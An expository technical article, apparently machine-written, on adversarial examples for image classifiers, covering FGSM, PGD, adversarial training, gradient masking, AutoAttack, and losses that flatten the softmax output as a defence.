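# Loss functions that flatten a classifier's output distribution as a defence against adversarial examples

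## Adversarial examples and the search for a cheaper defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is often too faint for a person to see. The standard defence, adversarial training, is slow because it feeds the model newly altered images throughout training. From about 2018, several research groups tried a faster approach. They left the training images unchanged and modified the loss function, the formula that scores a model's answers during training, to give the probabilities assigned to the possible labels a particular distribution.

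### From logits to probabilities

An image classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and picks one of K classes. Two datasets come up constantly in this literature: MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both have ten classes. For each picture the network computes K raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into the output distribution, K positive numbers that sum to 1:

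$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, while a class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The classifier chooses the class with the largest probability.

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy. For one image with true class $y$, this loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The loss is zero when $p_y$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Even when the classifier is already right, raising $p_y$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps widening the true class's lead over the other classes.

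A classifier given a picture of a cat might output logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for the classes cat, dog, ship and truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013, and the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.696 = 0.36$. The loss depends only on the cat's probability, so it would still be 0.36 if the remaining 0.304 were split equally among the other three classes instead of going mostly to dog. The gradient does depend on the split, and it pushes the dog logit down harder than the truck logit, in proportion to their probabilities. Losses designed to control the shape of the output act on how the remaining probability is split, and some also act on the cat's probability.

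### What counts as an adversarial example

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture, chose a wrong label, and used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. They succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one of their figures, the network labels quite different photographs "ostrich" after an imperceptible change to each.

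Adversarial changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still labelled about half correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data.

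Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give the usual formal definition. An input $x'$ is adversarial for an original $x$ if the distance between them is less than a small perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ and the classifier gives them different answers. The distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so the allowed inputs form a small box around the original image. For CIFAR-10, a common bound is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. For MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, researchers commonly allow 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

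A claim of robustness means little without a bound on how far an attacker may change each pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a bound of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can tell the pictures apart.

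A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and any defence in place. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internal workings, but may be able to send queries and read the answers, or may build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers test against it because it represents the worst case.

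### FGSM and PGD

Training a network means computing how the loss changes when the weights change. A white-box attacker holds the weights still and computes how the loss changes when the pixels change, which takes the same machinery and about the same effort. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

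$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny changes suffice. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values and the weights have average size $m$, then moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even though each value still changes by only $\varepsilon$, and even a CIFAR-10 thumbnail has 3,072 values. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In the paper's well-known example, a network called GoogLeNet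 correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence after a change of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, with a bound of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

Raising the loss is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for causing a mistake. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that with ten classes, a loss above $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, guarantees a wrong answer, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. Below that loss, the answer may be right or wrong.

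FGSM relies on a gradient measured at the original image and follows it for the whole distance. If the loss surface bends on the way, the step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and measures again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The set $S$ contains the allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that brings a point back into the box if it has left it. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the attack runs like this:

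1. Pick a random point in the box, so that each pixel value starts somewhere within 8 of its original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Reset any value that is now more than 8 from the original to the edge of the box.
5. Go back to step 2, for seven rounds during training and twenty in the hardest test.

An older version, the basic iterative method, starts from the image itself. The random start helps because some networks have a small kink in the loss surface at the image, where the gradient points away from the regions of high loss. Wiyatno and colleagues describe experiments in which a random nudge before a single FGSM step fooled such networks more often than plain FGSM did. A random start also makes each run different, so an attacker can repeat the attack many times and keep the most damaging result.

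Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. However, their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Mosbach and colleagues also stress that a network's accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst attack.

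A network's accuracy under attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD with white-box access. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack built its examples on an independently trained copy. With examples built on a copy that had only ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below that on untouched images.

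### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The same paper gave adversarial training the form in which most later work states it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the loss on a given image as large as possible. The outer minimisation looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of images, replaces the images with the results, keeps the correct labels, and takes an ordinary training step. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

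The strength of the inner attack matters. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM at larger bounds learned to handle only the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness against PGD. FGSM is therefore unreliable as the inner step, and PGD, the reliable alternative, takes more computation.

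Adversarial training is slow because every batch needs new adversarial examples, which take several passes through the network to make before each weight update. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) estimated that with strong attacks it may take 10 to 100 times as long as standard training. It also lowers accuracy on clean images because the network has to give a single label to the whole box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial drop when comparing models of the same architecture.

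### The appeal of a loss computed from the outputs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) discuss the drawbacks of some other early alternatives in *Distribution-restrained Softmax Loss for the Model Robustness*. Defensive distillation trains one network and then trains another on the first one's output probabilities, so the developer has to train twice. Radial basis units, a kind of artificial neuron that resists small perturbations better than the usual kinds, require substantial changes to the architecture.

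A loss computed only from the output distribution needs no attack and no second model, and it works with any architecture that ends in a softmax. The network already computes the K probabilities on every forward pass, so an extra term adds only a little arithmetic, and its gradient travels back through the network along with that of cross-entropy. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, advertised their version as "adversarial defense for free" and claimed that it matched or improved on the clean accuracy of cross-entropy.

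Such a loss omits the inner maximisation. In the min-max problem, a low worst-case loss means that no allowed change to the training images succeeds, to the extent that PGD has found the true maximum. A loss on the outputs for unmodified images constrains the network only at those images. Robustness in the surrounding box could arise as a side effect, but the formula does not guarantee it.

Wang and colleagues propose to "suppress the distribution diversity of softmax", using "diversity" to mean unevenness, although in ordinary use an even spread is the more diverse one. Their loss penalises the distance between the output distribution and a perfectly even one, which for four classes is 0.25 each. Reducing diversity in this sense raises the entropy of the distribution, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is largest when all the probabilities are equal.

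There are two ways to make an output distribution more even, and they differ in what happens to the true class. Flattening makes the probabilities of the wrong classes equal to one another, whatever the confidence in the true class. Softening lowers the probability of the true class, so that the whole distribution moves towards uniform. Applied to the cat picture, with the softened version exactly halfway to uniform, they give these figures:

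| | Cat (true) | Dog | Ship | Truck | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Flattened | 0.696 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Softened | 0.473 | 0.253 | 0.142 | 0.131 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Chen and colleagues designed their loss, Guided Complement Entropy, around flattening. Label smoothing, which Shafahi and colleagues study, softens the output by training the network towards a low-confidence target. A penalty on the unevenness of the whole distribution partly flattens and partly softens. The distinction matters in training because, as the cross-entropy column shows, flattening leaves cross-entropy unchanged, while softening doubles it in this example. A term that softens therefore works against cross-entropy on every image, and the weight a developer gives it determines how confident the network becomes.

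## How the shape of the output relates to robustness

The output distribution for an image shows the margin between the probability of the true class and that of the next most likely class. Whether an attacker can change the prediction depends on both the size of this margin and how fast it shrinks as the pixels change. A single output distribution doesn't show how fast the margin shrinks.

### The logit gap and the gradient gap

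Shafahi and colleagues combine the two quantities in a short estimate. Take an image $x$ with true class $y$, pick one wrong class $j$, and suppose that each logit is roughly a linear function of the pixels inside the small box of allowed changes. A change $\delta$ then shifts logit $k$ by $\delta^\top \nabla_x z_k$, and the classifier prefers $j$ to $y$ once

$$z_y + \delta^\top \nabla_x z_y < z_j + \delta^\top \nabla_x z_j$$

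So the attacker has to close a gap of $z_y - z_j$, and the change $\delta$ closes it by $\delta^\top(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y)$. If no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry of $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$. Each entry then contributes $\varepsilon$ times its absolute value. The sum of the absolute values is the $\ell_1$ norm, written $\|\cdot\|_1$, and the smallest change that reaches class $j$ is therefore about

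$$\varepsilon_j \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator is the gradient gap. An attacker may target any wrong class, so the estimate for the image is the smallest $\varepsilon_j$ over all wrong classes.

Shafahi and colleagues checked the formula by counting the test images whose estimate exceeded the perturbation bound, then comparing that share with the accuracy they measured under a one-step attack on cross-entropy:

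| Network | Bound | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% |

The prediction for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is close to its accuracy under a one-step attack, but that attack relies on the same linear assumption as the formula. Twenty-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 45.84%, about nine points below the prediction. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the prediction is far too low, probably because a linear approximation is poor over 30% of the pixel range. The ratio is more useful for judging whether a change in training raises or lowers robustness than for predicting accuracy under attack.

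The ratio rises if the logit gap is larger, if the logit gradients are smaller, or if the gradients of the true and wrong logits point the same way, so that any change that lowers one logit also lowers the other. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 shrinks the logit gap but shrinks the gradient gap much more, so the ratio goes up. They attribute the smaller logit gap to the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a network that gets many attacked training images wrong learns to keep the gap small.

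They then asked whether a loss that directly shrinks the logit gap would also shrink the gradient gap. The formula does not guarantee this. If the logit gap shrinks while the gradient gap stays the same, the network becomes easier to attack.

### Three outputs compared

Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to $e^{z_y - z_j}$, so the logit gap can be calculated from the output distribution as $\ln(p_y/p_j)$. The table shows three possible outputs of a ten-class classifier for the same image. The last column divides the smallest logit gap by 8/255, which gives the largest gradient gap at which an attack would still fail to change the prediction to the nearest wrong class.

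| Output | True class | Wrong classes | Smallest logit gap | Largest safe gradient gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | one at 0.09, eight at 0.00125 | 2.30 | 73 |
| B | 0.90 | nine at 0.0111 | 4.39 | 140 |
| C | 0.80 | nine at 0.0222 | 3.58 | 114 |

B is a flattened version of A. Flattening nearly doubles the gap to the strongest rival but reduces the gaps to the other eight classes from 6.58 to 4.39. With the true class held at 0.90, B's division of the remaining 0.10 makes the smallest gap as large as possible. In this best case for flattening, an attacker would need to change the input almost twice as much if the gradient gaps stayed the same.

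C is a softened version of B and loses some of that gain. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) proves that label smoothing is equivalent to cross-entropy plus a penalty on logit gaps, so it directly narrows those gaps.

The gradient gaps can change, however, because a loss on the outputs does not constrain the slopes of the logits. Two networks could both give output B for the same photograph but have gradient gaps of 100 and 1,000. By the linear estimate, an attacker would have to change the pixels by about 11 levels out of 255 to fool the first network, but by only about one level to fool the second.

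### Rescaling the logits

The output can also change a great deal without affecting robustness. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 6 and a gradient gap of 300. Its confidence in the true class is 99.8%, and the estimated smallest change to the input that would fool it is 6/300 = 0.02. Dividing all the logits by 10 reduces the logit gap to 0.6, the gradient gap to 30 and the confidence to 64.6%, but the estimate is still 0.02.

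This holds exactly, not just in the linear approximation. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest logit largest at every point in the box, so the two networks have the same adversarial examples. Training can therefore soften the outputs just by shrinking the weights of the last layer, which means that neither low nor high confidence is evidence of robustness.

The measured accuracy under attack can change, though, because PGD depends on the gradient of a loss, and that gradient depends on the scale of the logits.

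### Where the cross-entropy gradient points

PGD usually tries to raise cross-entropy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

Because the probabilities sum to 1, $1 - p_y$ is the total probability of the wrong classes. Substituting that sum and collecting terms gives

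$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each bracket is the direction that closes the gap to one wrong class. The attacker's gradient is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the probability of its class.

When the network is extremely confident, all the weights are tiny. This alone does little harm, since PGD keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient. But if the entries are small enough, the computer rounds them to zero and the pixels stop changing. Croce and Hein demonstrated this with a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, gave a much more accurate measurement of its robustness. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean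 images and 79.67% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on cross-entropy with the original logits. A combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

Flattening affects the direction of the gradient. In output A, one wrong class has 90% of the total weight, so the gradient is mostly the direction that leads to that class. In output B, every wrong class has 11% of the weight, so the gradient is the average of the directions towards all nine. One of the nine may be much easier to reach than the others because its gradient gap is large, but the other eight directions have equal weight and partly cancel it where they disagree. A flattened network can therefore do better against PGD than an unflattened one even if its nearest adversarial example is no further away.

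The cancellation can be complete. Take an input with a single pixel value $x$ and three classes. The true class has logit 0 everywhere, and the two wrong classes have logits $-1 + 2x$ and $-1 - 2x$. At $x = 0$ both wrong classes have probability 0.212, and the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$0.212 \times 2 + 0.212 \times (-2) = 0$$

PGD that starts from the unmodified input never moves, so an evaluator using a bound of 1 would record this input as robust. But $-1 + 2x$ is positive when $x > 0.5$, and $-1 - 2x$ is positive when $x < -0.5$, so any step longer than 0.5 in either direction changes the class. Half of the allowed interval therefore consists of adversarial examples. The gap ratio gives this distance correctly, since a logit gap of 1 divided by a gradient gap of 2 is 0.5.

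This is a small example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stall an attack or send it in the wrong direction although adversarial examples exist within the bound. The input is at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a nearby point. If a random start moves the input to $x = 0.1$, the wrong classes have probabilities of 0.257 and 0.172, the gradient is about 0.17, and PGD climbs to the edge of the interval. Alternatively, the attacker can pick one wrong class and maximise its logit minus the true class's. For the class with logit $-1 + 2x$, that difference has a slope of 2 everywhere, so the attack moves in a useful direction from the first step.

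### Aiming at one class at a time

A random start always works in that example because both directions lead to an error. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) gives a three-class example in which only one direction does. The attacker maximises the margin loss, $\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. One wrong logit exceeds the true one near the left edge of the allowed interval. The other gets closer to the true one towards the right edge but never exceeds it. An attack that starts in the right half moves to the right edge, where the classifier is still correct.

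With one random start, the attack succeeds half the time, and with two it succeeds 75% of the time. In a second version, where the region that leads to the error is narrower, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time. Gowal and colleagues' alternative, MultiTargeted, makes a separate run for each wrong class $j$, maximising $z_j - z_y$. It finds the error every time in both versions.

MultiTargeted provably finds the best possible attack on any classifier whose logits are linear in the input, provided that it runs at least once for each wrong class and the allowed set is convex, as the usual box is. Each difference $z_j - z_y$ is then linear too, so gradient ascent reaches the maximum of that difference from any starting point. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, so it can have separate peaks at different edges of the box, and the starting point determines which peak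 an attack reaches.

To estimate how often this would matter, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two random starts, ordinary PGD found an existing error 96.16% of the time. That rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach, and fell further with more classes. Good classifiers tend to leave few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is weakest on the networks most worth testing. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted. They still expected their method to work well where a network is close to linear inside the box.

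### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can also fail when only one wrong class competes with the true class. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms, $\nabla_x z_{max}$ (where $z_{max}$ is the largest wrong logit) and $-\nabla_x z_y$. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can happen when one term is much larger than the other.

Their toy example is a two-class classifier with a single input. The correct class at $x = 0$ is class 1, and the attacker may move up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the logit of class 1, while moving left raises the logit of class 2. At $x = 0$ the logit of class 1 has a much steeper slope, so the combined gradient points right. The attack therefore ends at +2, where class 1 is still ahead. The adversarial examples are towards −2, and following the gradient of class 2's logit alone would have led there.

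A real image has thousands of input values, and the two terms can conflict at each of them. Ma and colleagues measure this with the gradient imbalance ratio. They take only the input values at which the two terms have opposite signs and sort these by which term is larger. Within each group they add up the absolute values of the combined gradient, giving $r_1$ where $\nabla_x z_{max}$ is larger and $r_2$ where $-\nabla_x z_y$ is larger. The ratio is

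$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

Suppose an image has four values, with $\nabla_x z_{max} = (3, -1, 1, 2)$ and $-\nabla_x z_y = (-1, 4, -3, 1)$. The two terms have the same sign on the last value, so it doesn't count. On the first value, $\nabla_x z_{max}$ is larger in magnitude, and the combined gradient is 2. On the second and third, $-\nabla_x z_y$ is larger in magnitude, and the combined gradients are 3 and −2. So $r_1 = 2$, $r_2 = |3| + |-2| = 5$, and the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 means perfect balance.

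To get around the problem, Ma and colleagues built an attack called Margin Decomposition. It uses only one term of the margin loss for the first 20 steps, switching terms from one restart to the next, and the full loss for the remaining 80. They tested it on 17 networks, all trained with some form of adversarial training. For six of them, accuracy was more than two percentage points lower than under the best existing single attack. Adversarial interpolation, a variant of adversarial training with altered labels, had an accuracy of 73.05% under PGD but 45.07% under Margin Decomposition. The corresponding figures for standard adversarial training were 45.32% and 44.70%. Restarts did little to strengthen PGD. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, it still left the adversarial interpolation network with 70.70% accuracy on 1,000 test images.

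Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a likely cause because three of the worst-affected networks used it. Training with smoothed labels pushes the network to give all wrong classes the same logit. They argue that this tends to shrink the input gradients of those logits, so the true class's term dominates. The imbalance ratio rose when they added label smoothing to both ordinary and adversarial training. Losses designed to flatten the output may have the same effect, since they also push the wrong classes towards equality, but none of the 17 networks was trained with such a loss without adversarial training.

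Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, consider this explanation too absolute. When they varied the PGD attack on a label-smoothed network, new starting points lowered accuracy the most, larger steps the second most, and a different loss the least. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss alone changed accuracy from 74.83% to 74.10%. They concluded that PGD gets stuck in poor local maxima on such networks, but admitted that they had not found out why label smoothing causes this. There is good evidence that smoothing misdirects PGD, but much less agreement about how.

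### Tests that expose masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and the other partially. Some of those defences contained operations with no usable derivative, and others added randomness. A loss on the output distribution needs neither to mask gradients. The computed gradient is correct but still leads the attack in the wrong direction, so the remedy is a better search for adversarial examples.

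Evaluators can make several changes to PGD:

- Restart it from many random points in the box.
- Search over step sizes. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual setting, a fixed step of about a tenth of the bound on cross-entropy, was never the best choice for any model they tried. They advise tuning the step size, the optimiser and the loss with one start, then spending the remaining computing time on restarts.
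- Replace cross-entropy with a margin loss aimed at each wrong class in turn.
- Remove the perturbation bound. If accuracy doesn't then fall to zero, the attack is failing.

Passing some of these tests is weak evidence against gradient masking. Shafahi and colleagues ran three checks on a network trained with logit squeezing, a penalty on large logits, and concluded that it was not masking its gradients. An unbounded attack reduced accuracy to zero, nine random restarts lowered it only from 52.30% to 49.86%, and increasing the attack from twenty steps to 1,000 lowered it to 40.94%. But the 11-point drop with more steps means that the twenty-step attack had stopped well short of the worst case, and the unbounded attack provides little evidence about whether the gradients are useful within 8/255 of the image.

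### AutoAttack

Because each of these tests requires choices that an evaluator can get wrong, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard set called AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step starts at twice the perturbation bound. At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point found so far.

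One of the two runs maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling all the logits has no effect because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same constant. The formula is also useful on a flattened output. When the second- and third-largest logits are equal, its gradient is the difference between the gradients of those two wrong logits, divided by the gap between them and the largest logit, so an attack that follows it starts by breaking the tie. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time.

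The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. Ma and colleagues note that its early steps can go outside the box, which helps it avoid imbalanced gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes the image at random, up to 5,000 times, and relies only on the scores the network returns. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

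Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. The starkest result was for a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had published in 2020, which had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy but 0.00% under Auto-PGD on the DLR loss. By contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.75% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 44.04% under all four AutoAttack attacks together. Gowal and colleagues had reached 44.03% with MultiTargeted. When very different attacks agree this closely, the measured accuracy is probably near the true robust accuracy.

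No single attack loss is enough to test robustness. Across the 49 networks, the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse than the best of the four attacks, and the DLR attack was up to 12 points worse. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reaches the same conclusion and finds that switching from one loss to another within a single PGD run lowers the classifier's accuracy more than using either loss alone.

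Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack, but it has become the usual test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that used it to score more than 120 defences. AutoAttack also works well against networks with imbalanced gradients. It cut the adversarial interpolation network's accuracy to 36.46%, compared with 45.07% for Margin Decomposition alone. When Ma and colleagues added their own attacks to the set, accuracy fell by at most another 0.4 points on any network. Imbalanced gradients are therefore mainly a reason to distrust results that rely on PGD.

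### Warning signs

Many papers on output-shape losses appeared without an AutoAttack result. Their readers can still look for signs of masking in the results that the papers do report. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
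- An unbounded attack fails to reduce accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling inside the box finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation bound doesn't give the attacker more success.

Accuracy that rises as an attack takes more steps is another sign that the attack is missing adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network scored 64.01% against 10 steps of PGD, 74.83% against 20 and 73.15% against 40. They shortened the steps in proportion, so the attack could travel the same total distance each time, and the finer searches should have done at least as well as the coarse one. They explain that long steps can jump clear of a misleading region. Attacks with better starting points later brought the network's accuracy close to zero. The accuracy of their two adversarially trained networks varied by about one percentage point over the same three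 settings.

The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but later authors began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample called Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. The paper that introduced this defence reported none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a bound of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise at each step, accuracy dropped to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

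That defence depends on randomness, but Ma and colleagues found the same thing in networks that don't use any. They checked four networks with strongly imbalanced gradients for all five signs and found none. PGD did more damage than FGSM, unbounded attacks always succeeded, and examples transferred from an ordinary network were weaker than white-box ones. For 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, they tried 100,000 random samples around each image and found no adversarial examples. PGD still overestimated the accuracy of all four networks by 20 points or more.

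## Penalising distance from the uniform distribution

The most direct way to even out a classifier's outputs is to measure how far each one is from equal probabilities and add that distance to the training loss. Wang and colleagues did this in their distribution-restrained softmax loss, which they first posted in March 2023 and presented at an AI safety workshop that August:

$$L = -\ln p_y + \tau \, d(p,u), \qquad d(p,u) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2}$$

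Here $p$ is the output distribution, $u$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, and $\tau$ is a weight that the developer chooses. With $\tau = 0$ the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

### The runner-up class

The idea came from an observation on MNIST. For each digit, Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the second most likely class before an attack with the network's output probabilities after it. The two were roughly alike for every digit except 1. So if the second most likely class for a picture of a 4 is 9, an attack will probably make the network classify it as a 9. They hypothesised that this would be harder if the second class had a lower probability. They then proposed that the shape of the whole output distribution affects robustness.

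*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) found that in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with bounds below 50 out of 255, the logit that was originally second-largest was the first to overtake the largest. It also found that the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change at small bounds depends largely on how many images have a narrow gap between the top two logits.

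Part of the pattern comes from the attack, though, because FGSM and PGD on cross-entropy mainly push inputs towards a dominant runner-up class. Cubuk and colleagues also tried a one-step attack that targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. Under this attack, the error rate grew roughly with the square of the bound, rather than roughly in proportion to it as under FGSM.

We also can't tell how hard it is for a class to win just from knowing that it will. The difficulty depends on the gradient gap as well as the logit gap, and the MNIST comparison involved only probabilities.

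### What the distance measures

Expanding the square gives a simpler formula for the penalty. Because the probabilities sum to 1,

$$d^2 = \sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{2}{K}\sum_k p_k + \frac{1}{K} = \sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{K}$$

The distance therefore depends only on the sum of the squared probabilities, and large probabilities dominate that sum. A true class at 0.90 contributes 0.81, while another class at 0.09 contributes 0.0081. The table shows the formula's result for each of the three example outputs from the previous section, with their entropies for later comparison.

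| Output | True class | Wrong classes | Distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | one at 0.09, eight at 0.00125 | 0.847 | 0.38 |
| B (A flattened) | 0.90 | nine at 0.0111 | 0.843 | 0.54 |
| C (B softened) | 0.80 | nine at 0.0222 | 0.738 | 0.94 |

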